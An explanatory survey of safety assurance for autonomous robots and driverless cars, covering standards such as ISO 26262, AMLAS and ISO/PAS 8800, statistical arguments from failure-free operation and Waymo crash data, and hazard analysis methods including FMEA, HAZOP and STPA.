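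Tests of the parts cannot replace a test of the assembly. If the detector takes 0.2 s on the developers' computer but 0.35 s on the robot's smaller one, the robot rolls another 22.5 cm and stops 7.5 cm from the person, although every part passed its own test. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar real case, a robotic arm for grasping debris in space. Some of the 20 requirements engineers had written for the arm looked satisfactory in simulation but conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

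ISO 26262 also allows a team to split one demanding requirement between two parts. Two independent level B channels can together meet a level D requirement, which is often cheaper than building one channel to level D. The saving depends on the channels being independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises teams not to assume independence and, where possible, to measure by experiment how often the channels fail together.

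### AMLAS, a method for learned components

The downward path stops at the learned detector. Engineers can't give requirements to the parts of a neural network, because it consists of numbers that training has set and no single number has the job of recognising wheelchairs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore apply the discipline to the steps that produce the network. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence. For the office robot, the main ones would be:

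| Stage | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out which of the robot's safety requirements fall on the person detector | Descriptions of robot, building and detector; the detector's safety requirements |
| Requirements | Turns them into targets for performance and robustness that a test can measure | The targets; results of expert review or simulation |
| Data | Specifies, gathers and checks pictures | Data requirements and their justification; a log of how the team obtained the data; validation results |
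| Learning | Trains many models and selects one | A log of design decisions; internal test results |
| Verification | Has independent people test the selected model on new pictures | Test results; a justification of the choice of pictures |
| Deployment | Installs the model and checks that earlier assumptions hold | A log of assumptions; results from tests on the robot itself |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a car that must recognise stop signs. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a second version of the example with more detail on the data.

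During scoping, the team first decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. Each sign appears in many frames, which the car's decision software combines, so the team can convert that chance into a requirement per frame. In the example, the detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 m. It also has to keep false detections to fewer than 1% of frames and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

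These numbers depend heavily on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false sign in 1% of frames means one about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision software waits until several frames show the same sign.

**Requirements.** Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors accounts for missed, false and badly placed detections. The detector has to reach the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. A detector could make up for missed signs by placing the others very accurately, so the team has to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

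The wording needs just as much care. Hawkins's version of the requirement on false signs is that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He evidently means the same 1% limit, but read literally, the sentence could permit false signs in 99% of frames. Expert review at this stage is meant to catch such mistakes.

AMLAS's criteria for data are relevance to the place of use, accurate labelling, balance between classes and completeness. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, for a car that will drive in the UK. The team removes images of signs that British roads don't have, but this doesn't add the British signs that the German images lack.

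Completeness is harder to achieve because the six conditions have three or four values each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Covering every combination for all 43 classes would take at least 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations cannot occur, but many that can will still be missing. The team fills gaps such as heavy rain with artificial images, and then has to check that these are similar enough to real ones.

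**Learning.** The team saves training time by starting from a network that an autonomous truck has already used. It records its reasons for each choice. Training is partly random, so repeated runs produce different models. The team considers only the models that meet the targets and selects the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.

In verification, people who took no part in development test the selected model on their own images. They deliberately include a larger share of hard cases than the car would normally meet, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins reports that the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Using this result requires showing that real fog on the car's routes stays below that level.

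Formal verification can also prove that small changes to a given picture will not change the network's answer. Paterson and colleagues note that the technique cannot yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. Bloomfield and colleagues object more fundamentally that robustness around individual pictures provides no evidence that the whole system is robust. The car will meet scenes that don't closely resemble any picture in the set, and the proof does not cover them.

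**Deployment.** The car's computer may need a compressed model that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the tests on that computer. The team also has to monitor the model in service, because use can reveal hazards the designers missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it sometimes identified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not listed this as a hazard and had to revisit their original analysis.

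### What the standards now ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, brings a similar process into the car industry. According to Hawkins, developers have to trace each requirement on an AI system to a vehicle safety requirement or a possible cause of error, and analyse their data sets for gaps that could make the system unsafe. Each test needs a pass criterion, and testing progresses from single components to the AI system in the vehicle. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some possible inputs, its developers have to tell the vehicle team, which can then add a safeguard. ISO 26262 still applies to random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults.

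ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole driving system. It applies to level 3 features, which may ask a person to take over, and to level 4 features, which need no such help within their operating domain. Developers must define how much risk is acceptable, design for safety, verify and validate the system, and monitor it in the field. The annex on AI sets no requirements. The specification exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, including the robotaxis then on the road.

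Both documents rank below a full international standard. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. It has also registered projects to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series, with one part for vocabulary and another for general requirements that apply to any AI method. Work on a report of worked examples began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* forecasts a third edition of that standard in 2027, with guidance on machine learning.

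Aviation is further behind with its joint standard, partly because it has to replace more of its existing practice. Under its software standards, developers are expected to trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but a neural network has no lines of code that correspond to a requirement such as "recognise the runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its alternative "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in how a model learned from data. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an EASA concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance. It covered Level 1 applications, in which the machine only assists a person, and not autonomous systems. EASA has since published the results of a two-year research project on concrete ways to comply.

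The American-based body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a process standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from that month on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due in mid-2027.

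### Whether a good process makes a safe product

A team can follow every step and still build something dangerous. Its reviewers may share a blind spot, or the team may treat the documents as paperwork to complete after it has made the real decisions. The integrity levels are also a matter of judgement. A level D function requires more work than a level B one, but the levels don't indicate how many design errors the extra work will prevent. Critics conclude that the evidence has to come from the product itself.

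Defenders can reply that the standards already require tests of the product at every tier, and that nobody can interpret the results without knowing the process. Suppose two person detectors both score 95% on the same pictures, but one team had accidentally used those pictures for training, while the other had never seen them. The first team's score is almost no evidence of how its detector will handle new people. The detectors may still look equally good in the test, and only a record of how each team handled its data reveals the difference.

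This reply makes a convincing case for keeping process evidence, but it doesn't show how much a given process improves safety. Paterson and colleagues cite applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and a wildfire alert system, which indicate that teams can use the method to produce a clear argument. None of this evidence compares the accident records of systems built with and without AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues also list basic questions as open, including how to define precise safety metrics for a learned component and how to justify the requirements on its data.

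### When one network replaces the modules

The discussion so far assumes that a system has separate parts. Some developers instead, with good reason, train a single end-to-end network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and speed. Engineers who divide the work into modules must also decide what each module passes to the next, and they may discard something useful. For example, a detector that reports only "person, 4 m, standing" leaves out whether the person is looking at a phone. In end-to-end training, the network itself learns which details matter.

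An end-to-end network makes assurance harder from the first stage of AMLAS. If the office robot used one, the team would have no person detector to which it could assign the requirement for 95% of frames. It could only set requirements on the robot's movements, in every situation that its domain allows. If the robot brushed against someone in a grey suit, engineers could not easily tell whether it had failed to detect the person or had planned a path too close to them. Retraining to correct the fault could also change how the robot behaves at doors and corners, so the team would have to repeat tests unrelated to the fault.

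Labelling also depends on how the network learns. When annotators mark where a person is in a picture, other people can check the mark. If the network learns by imitating human drivers, the label is whatever the driver did, which may have been a bad choice or one of several good ones. Networks that learn by trial and error have no labelled answers, and Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS needs further work before it fits them.

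Developers can train the network to produce an additional output listing the people it has detected. This helps with diagnosis, but an accurate list does not prove that the network uses the same information when it steers. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally verify learned vision against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though they think suitable properties could exist for learned planning. If one network does both, there is no boundary between vision and planning at which engineers could state those properties.

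They advise limiting how far safety depends on any learned part, and considering a separate safety monitor. The office robot could have a simple circuit that reads the laser scanner directly and applies the brakes when anything in the robot's path comes too close. Engineers could specify this circuit, give it an integrity level and test it in the conventional way, whatever the network did. The circuit would not stop the robot from parking in front of a fire door, because nothing is about to collide there. To find out whether the network avoids fire doors, the team would have to run the whole robot many times and record where it stops.

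## Confidence from measured performance

An end-to-end network has few parts that engineers can inspect, but they can still count how often the whole machine harms someone. Those who trust this evidence most argue that it addresses safety directly, because safety is about harm. The count also includes harm from causes that nobody thought of, whereas a proof covers only what its model includes. For example, a car hitting a pedestrian is counted whether the fault lay in the specification, the training data or a worn brake.

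The drawback is that serious harm is rare, so a useful count can take a very long time.

### How much clean running a claim needs

Suppose the owners of the office robot will accept at most one harmful contact in 10,000 hours, a rate r of 0.0001 per hour. A robot with exactly this rate has a chance of 1 − r of getting through any one hour without a contact. Its chance of getting through n hours is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). The team wants n to be large enough to make this chance small, because a clean record is then hard to explain unless the robot is better than the limit. For a confidence level C, the team sets e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

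n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the robot needs 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 hours without a harmful contact. One robot working ten hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 12 years. Twelve identical robots in similar buildings could do it in one year. If one harmful contact occurs, the total required rises to about 47,400 hours.

The 95% means that a robot exactly at the limit would produce such a clean record only one time in 20. It is not the probability that this robot meets the limit. The calculation assumes that the test hours resemble normal use. If the robot spent its 30,000 hours in empty corridors at night, the team would have learned almost nothing about how it behaves around people.

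Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. They also calculated the mileage for two harder tasks, and for less serious outcomes:

| Task, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
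|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. The death rate for human drivers, against which the cars are compared, also changes during testing. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in the 19 years to 2013.

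*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates like these for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which comes from the exact calculation above, but it matters for very safe cars. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's basic formula for showing an improvement gives about 78 million miles. That can't be right, because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million.

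### The limits that researchers found in 1993

This difficulty arose long before driverless cars. Aircraft requirements commonly allow less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and in 1993 two pairs of researchers examined whether testing could support a claim that software fails so rarely.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They add that one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

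Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but this can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment, in which six rounds of bug removal had cut one program's probability of failure from 0.98 per input to about 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 removals, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

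Faster testing helps only systems that rarely receive an input. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can be enough. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so its tests take about as long as real flight.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. The paper cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of those faults hardly improves the system, and the fix may introduce a worse one.

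They also worked out how to predict future performance from a clean record when the assessor knows nothing else. After t clean hours, the probability of another s clean hours is t / (t + s). The office robot's first 1,000 clean hours would give it an even chance of another 1,000 and only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. An assessor would need to see a billion clean hours to give a system an even chance of another billion.

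Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accepted that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the software that runs the tests works correctly and whether the answers are judged correctly. They also explained that they had not proposed a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, as some readers had thought. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. The owner of a modest fleet could afford the office robot's 30,000 hours, but almost no one could afford a billion.

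### Adding evidence from before the test

An engineering team usually has evidence about its system beyond hours of failure-free operation, which may include proofs, design reviews and test results for the parts. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with operating experience, but in its usual form it requires the team to state how probable it considers every possible failure rate. Few people could do that without making up details, and the result can depend heavily on those details.

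Conservative Bayesian inference requires the team to state only the prior beliefs it can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most one harmful contact in 100,000 hours". The method then considers every complete set of prior beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

For the robot, the claim is still that it causes at most one harmful contact in 10,000 hours. The least favourable beliefs put 90% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 hours, the worst rate that the team's statement allows for that 90%. They put the remaining 10% just above one in 10,000, where the claim is barely false. A robot barely over the limit is the hardest kind of bad robot to detect, because it often completes a test without a harmful contact.

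Suppose the robot then runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. The probability of this is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 at the better rate and e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 at the worse rate. Weighting these by the prior beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.905 ≈ 0.814 and 0.1 × 0.368 ≈ 0.037. The probability that the claim is true is therefore at least 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%.

The hours needed to reach 95% depend strongly on the starting point:

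| Prior confidence in at most one contact per 100,000 hours | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |

A team with good prior evidence can save more than two thirds of the 30,000 hours, while a team that is only 50% confident saves nothing. The same approach works for road miles. If a developer could justify 90% confidence that its cars' death rate is at most a tenth of that of human drivers, about 76 million miles without a death would support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

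The 90% needs its own evidence, and the approach is most open to abuse here. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so the team would need eight earlier successes to justify 90%. Each success would have to be a system that had demonstrably met the same strict limit, and few robot makers have eight such systems.

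### Scenario tests and simulation

A team can stage a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one. In a scenario test for the office robot, a dummy on a trolley comes round a blind corner at 1.5 m/s, and the robot passes if it stops 0.3 m away. The team can repeat the test with different loads, lighting and clothing. However, passing 990 out of 1,000 tests doesn't give an accident rate, because nobody yet knows how often people come round the corner like that. To get that rate, the team has to multiply each scenario's failure probability by how often the scenario occurs in use.

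Simulators make it possible to run far more tests, but most are wasted if dangerous events are as rare in the simulator as in normal life. Suppose a person steps out at a corner once in 1,000 passes, and the robot hits one in 1,000 of those people, which makes one contact in a million passes. If the team makes someone step out in half of the simulated passes, it will see a contact about once in 2,000 passes and so need 500 times fewer passes to see the same number of contacts. It then corrects for the exaggeration by weighting each contact by the real rate of people stepping out divided by the simulated rate, or 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 simulated passes it would expect ten contacts, which count as 0.02 contacts after weighting, and 0.02 in 20,000 is the original rate of one in a million.

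In 2023, Feng and colleagues applied this idea to driverless cars. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to create dangerous situations at critical moments, and reported that this shortened testing by several orders of magnitude.

The correction is only as accurate as the frequencies it uses. If people step out once in 200 passes, the robot's true contact rate is five times the estimate. Oversampling also can't help with events the simulator can't produce.

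A team therefore has to show that the simulator is credible for the particular claim it supports. The team can decide how large a difference between simulator and reality it will tolerate, then run the same scenarios in both, including conditions nobody used to tune the simulator. A simulator that reproduces the robot's stopping distance to within 5 cm may provide good evidence about the brakes but be useless for judging whether the camera can pick out a grey suit.

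Bloomfield and colleagues had several problems testing a self-driving golf cart early in its development. They used a fully virtual road and a laboratory in which the real cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels. Simulating the full laser scan was too slow, so they simulated only the 30 degrees straight ahead. The simulator also covered only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and its timing varied between runs. The tests were therefore not repeatable, so if a result differed after a software change, the change might not have been the cause.

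The laboratory tests exposed three problems that had not appeared in the virtual ones:

- The vision software often classified a picture of a car on a white panel as a bed.
- After a single braking instruction, even a mistaken one, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
- The laser scanner, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes missed obstacles there.

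The white background probably caused the first problem, so that problem may not be good evidence of how the cart would perform on real roads. Bloomfield and colleagues had also scaled down the distances to fit the room, which made the cart's distance measurements vary more. The other two problems raise doubts about the cart itself, since real roads also have blind spots and false alarms. Tests on a track or on public roads would be even more realistic, but they are harder to repeat and riskier for other people.

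### Waymo's crash record

Data from real traffic do not depend on how realistic a simulator is, and Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, now has enough for some firm conclusions. The company reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes its announcement that the analysis covers five areas, including Atlanta for the first time. The other four are Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

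Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The last column below is a calculation from Waymo's figures and shows how far chance alone could move each result, at 95% confidence:

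| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first range is the widest because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 50 expected at the benchmark rate. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the group with fewer crashes, so the size of the human total hardly matters. Using its own earlier data, Waymo found that the range barely changes once the human total exceeds 100 million miles. This addresses the objection that Waymo's 220 million miles are too few to compare with the trillions that Americans drive each year.

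Early results based on a few crashes can mislead. At 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who worked at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That was only about three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. The current figure of 0.71 is well within that range. The estimated reduction in serious injuries has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction, citing a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, and an update at about 170 million miles put it at 92%. The newest figures are Waymo's own, calculated with methods and benchmarks it has published in peer-reviewed journals.

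Some errors in the comparison don't shrink as the cars drive more miles. Many crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 and the reduction from 82% to 73%, which is still large. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its cars look worse by comparison. It also can't fully match the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, because police records don't list such vehicles for human drivers either, so a collision between two other cars caused by a robotaxi stopping abruptly would not be counted.

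The record is not yet enough to answer RAND's question about deaths. Waymo's comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would give only 91% confidence that the cars were no worse. That rate also covers motorways, lorries and motorcycles, so it is a poor match for city robotaxis. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but this is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

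Independent researchers reached a similar result for injuries. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall.

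The second figure varied widely between cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo itself reports reductions of 85% for airbag crashes and 90% for injury crashes. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the gap shows how much a headline percentage depends on what analysts count.

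### What other operators disclose

American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many miles the vehicles drive or whether a person was supervising. According to IIHS, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not.

Nobody outside those companies can therefore calculate their crash rates. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles. Ten crashes would be an alarming record if the vehicles had driven one million miles, but an excellent one if they had driven 100 million.

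Even the crash counts need a lot of cleaning. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate records and about a quarter of the reported crashes, some because the automation was off or no crash had occurred. It judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for a person to report to the police. Until 2025, scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. IIHS considers the present reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

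Measured performance therefore strongly supports confidence in Waymo's safety but provides almost no support for confidence in other operators. Waymo's record is not evidence about another company's software.

### New software and new cities

Critics of mileage evidence, including Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, object that miles driven before an update describe a system that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini explained that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, so a long record from before the fix sets no limit on the failure rate after it. They added that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to work out reliability in another.

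Supporters of measured performance can reply that a large fleet quickly builds a record for a new version. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week at the time of its 170-million-mile update. The human benchmark is 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version needs to drive 3 / 0.23 ≈ 13 million miles without such a crash to compare favourably, which takes a little over three weeks.

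The reply works less well for stricter claims. Reaching the 275 million miles for deaths would take about 69 weeks, and the developers will probably have changed the software again by then. It is also much harder to show that a new version is as good as the old one than to show that it beats human drivers. Waymo's earlier record is about three serious-injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, so a new version would need about 220 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. That would take 55 weeks, during which the public would be exposed to any new fault.

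After an update, developers can use the old record as prior evidence with reduced confidence, rerun old scenarios on the new version, and release it to a few cars first. Discarding the record after every update would be excessive, because some changes, such as a new colour scheme on the passengers' screen, are unrelated to braking. But carrying the whole record forward would mean assuming that the update changed nothing important, which the developers need to show. In the robot example, reducing prior confidence from 90% to 70% raised the requirement from 8,300 to 23,300 clean hours. The right reduction depends on what the developers changed and how well they understand its effects, so they can't determine it from the record alone.

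A new city raises the same problem without any change to the software. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none in any of them. The three results are not equally good evidence:

| City | Waymo's miles | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | less than 0.1% |
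| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 29% |

Cars no safer than human drivers would have nearly a one in three chance of a clean record in Atlanta. Most of the confidence about serious injuries there therefore has to come from other cities, and it applies only to the extent that Atlanta's roads, weather and drivers resemble theirs. None of the cities where Waymo had operated by then had much snow, so its record offers almost no evidence about driving in snow.

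### What an average can hide

A system can have a good overall safety rate and still have a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose a fleet of office robots has a million encounters with people, 2,000 of them with wheelchair users. The robots injure the person in one in 200 encounters with wheelchair users and one in 100,000 encounters with everyone else, which makes about ten injuries in each group. The overall rate is one injury in 50,000 encounters, but the risk per encounter is 500 times higher for wheelchair users than for everyone else.

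Waymo's figures also vary by type of crash. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the benchmark predicts (13 against 340), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (73 against 139). Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table doesn't show who hit whom, so the cause could be careless drivers behind the robotaxis, unexpected braking by the robotaxis, or both.

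Breaking the figures down like this is the usual answer to the objection, and it works for faults that are common enough. But every division leaves fewer crashes in each group, which makes the estimates less certain. If the robots had met only 200 wheelchair users, they would most likely have hurt one or none, and the analysts could easily have attributed that to chance. The analysts also have to think of counting wheelchair users separately.

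Crash figures leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. For example, a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to any rate in Waymo's comparison. Developers can also count events like this, along with hard braking and near misses, and these happen often enough to give an early warning. To decide which events to look for, developers first need an idea of how the system could do harm.

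## Confidence from finding and controlling hazards

In a hazard-based approach, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent. They then ask which system states could lead to it and what would keep the system out of those states.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and critic of safety cases, has made the best-known argument for this approach. She points out that many accidents happen although every part works as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's systems blocked it until those switches showed that the aircraft was on the ground. The pilots expected reverse thrust and raised the engine power to stop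 sooner, but the aircraft accelerated forwards and hit a motorway embankment.

Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) distinguish safety from reliability. An office robot that stops in front of a fire door, as its specification requires, is reliable but unsafe. If it instead broke down in its dock every morning, it would be unreliable but would harm nobody.

Older methods divide a system into parts, study how each part can fail and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this worked for electromechanical systems, whose parts interacted in a few known ways. Software allows far more interactions, and its errors, like human decisions, are not random failures. Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as a control problem, that of keeping the interactions among software, people and organisations within limits.

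One example is a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to rest, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Changing the software to give pilots the missing feedback was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

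Developers of autonomous systems often overlook the wider setting in which the technology is used. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstration projects that the York programme supported. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, applied a method for studying the work system around the technology. In intensive care, for example, nurses at the bedside can notice what a machine has missed, and Preston and colleagues warn that automation could take them away from the bedside.

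### Looking for failures and deviations

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The team lists the ways each part can fail, then the causes, then the effect at each higher level. In the office robot, worn brake pads weaken the braking, so the robot stops too late. The team usually scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to deal with first. The product alone is a poor guide to priorities, because very different failures can get the same score. On five-point scales, a catastrophic but very rare failure that is fairly hard to detect scores 5 × 1 × 4 = 20, the same as a minor, frequent failure that is easier to detect (2 × 5 × 2).

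A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended. A small team with different specialisms applies a set of guidewords to each element of the design and asks what each word would mean there. Hawkins and colleagues interpret the usual guidewords for perception and suggest two more, which are the last two in this table:

| Guideword | Possible deviation in the robot's perception |
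|---|---|
| More | It reports two people where there is one |
| Less | It reports one person where there are two |
| As well as | It marks an open lift as part of the corridor |
| Part of | It detects a seated person but not her outstretched leg |
| Other than | It classifies a crouching person as a chair |
| Intermittent | It detects a person in three frames and loses him in the next four |
| Erroneous but credible | It places a person 3 m away who is 2 m away |

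A credible error is especially awkward, because a simple plausibility check would reject a distance of 300 m but accept 3 m.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend HAZOP early on and FMEA once the team knows which components it will use. They give the example of a shuttle bus whose cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so that it may drive too close to the footpath. The team could not have found that weakness before choosing the cameras. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* asks teams to examine infrastructure as well as sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For the office robot, infrastructure would include the building's wireless network.

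Both methods look for departures from the design, so neither is well suited to the robot at the fire door.

### STPA step by step

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the team first asks everyone with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. For the office robot, these might be injury, property damage and the loss of confidential post.

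The team then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. A robot blocking an escape route is a hazard, while brake failure is only one possible cause of a hazard. A team that begins with causes may overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. For example, the hazard that the robot blocks an escape route becomes the constraint that it must keep escape routes clear. A second constraint limits the damage if the first one fails, by requiring that somebody find out the route is blocked and move the robot.

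Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what information comes back. The building manager decides where and when the robot may run. The robot's planning software sends commands to the motors and brakes. The scanner and camera supply information about the corridor, and the staff receive status messages. Every controller, human or software, has a process model, its picture of what it controls. The manager's process model may come from last year's floor plan.

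The team then examines each order in the diagram. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, list four ways in which an order can be unsafe. Applied to the order to stop, they might give:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the order to stop |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A person stands in the path and the robot drives on |
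| Given when it is unsafe | The robot stops in front of a fire door |
| Given too early, too late or out of sequence | The order comes when a person is 1 m away and the robot needs 1.5 m |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The robot sets off again before a slow walker has passed |

The fire door now appears in the analysis even though no part has failed.

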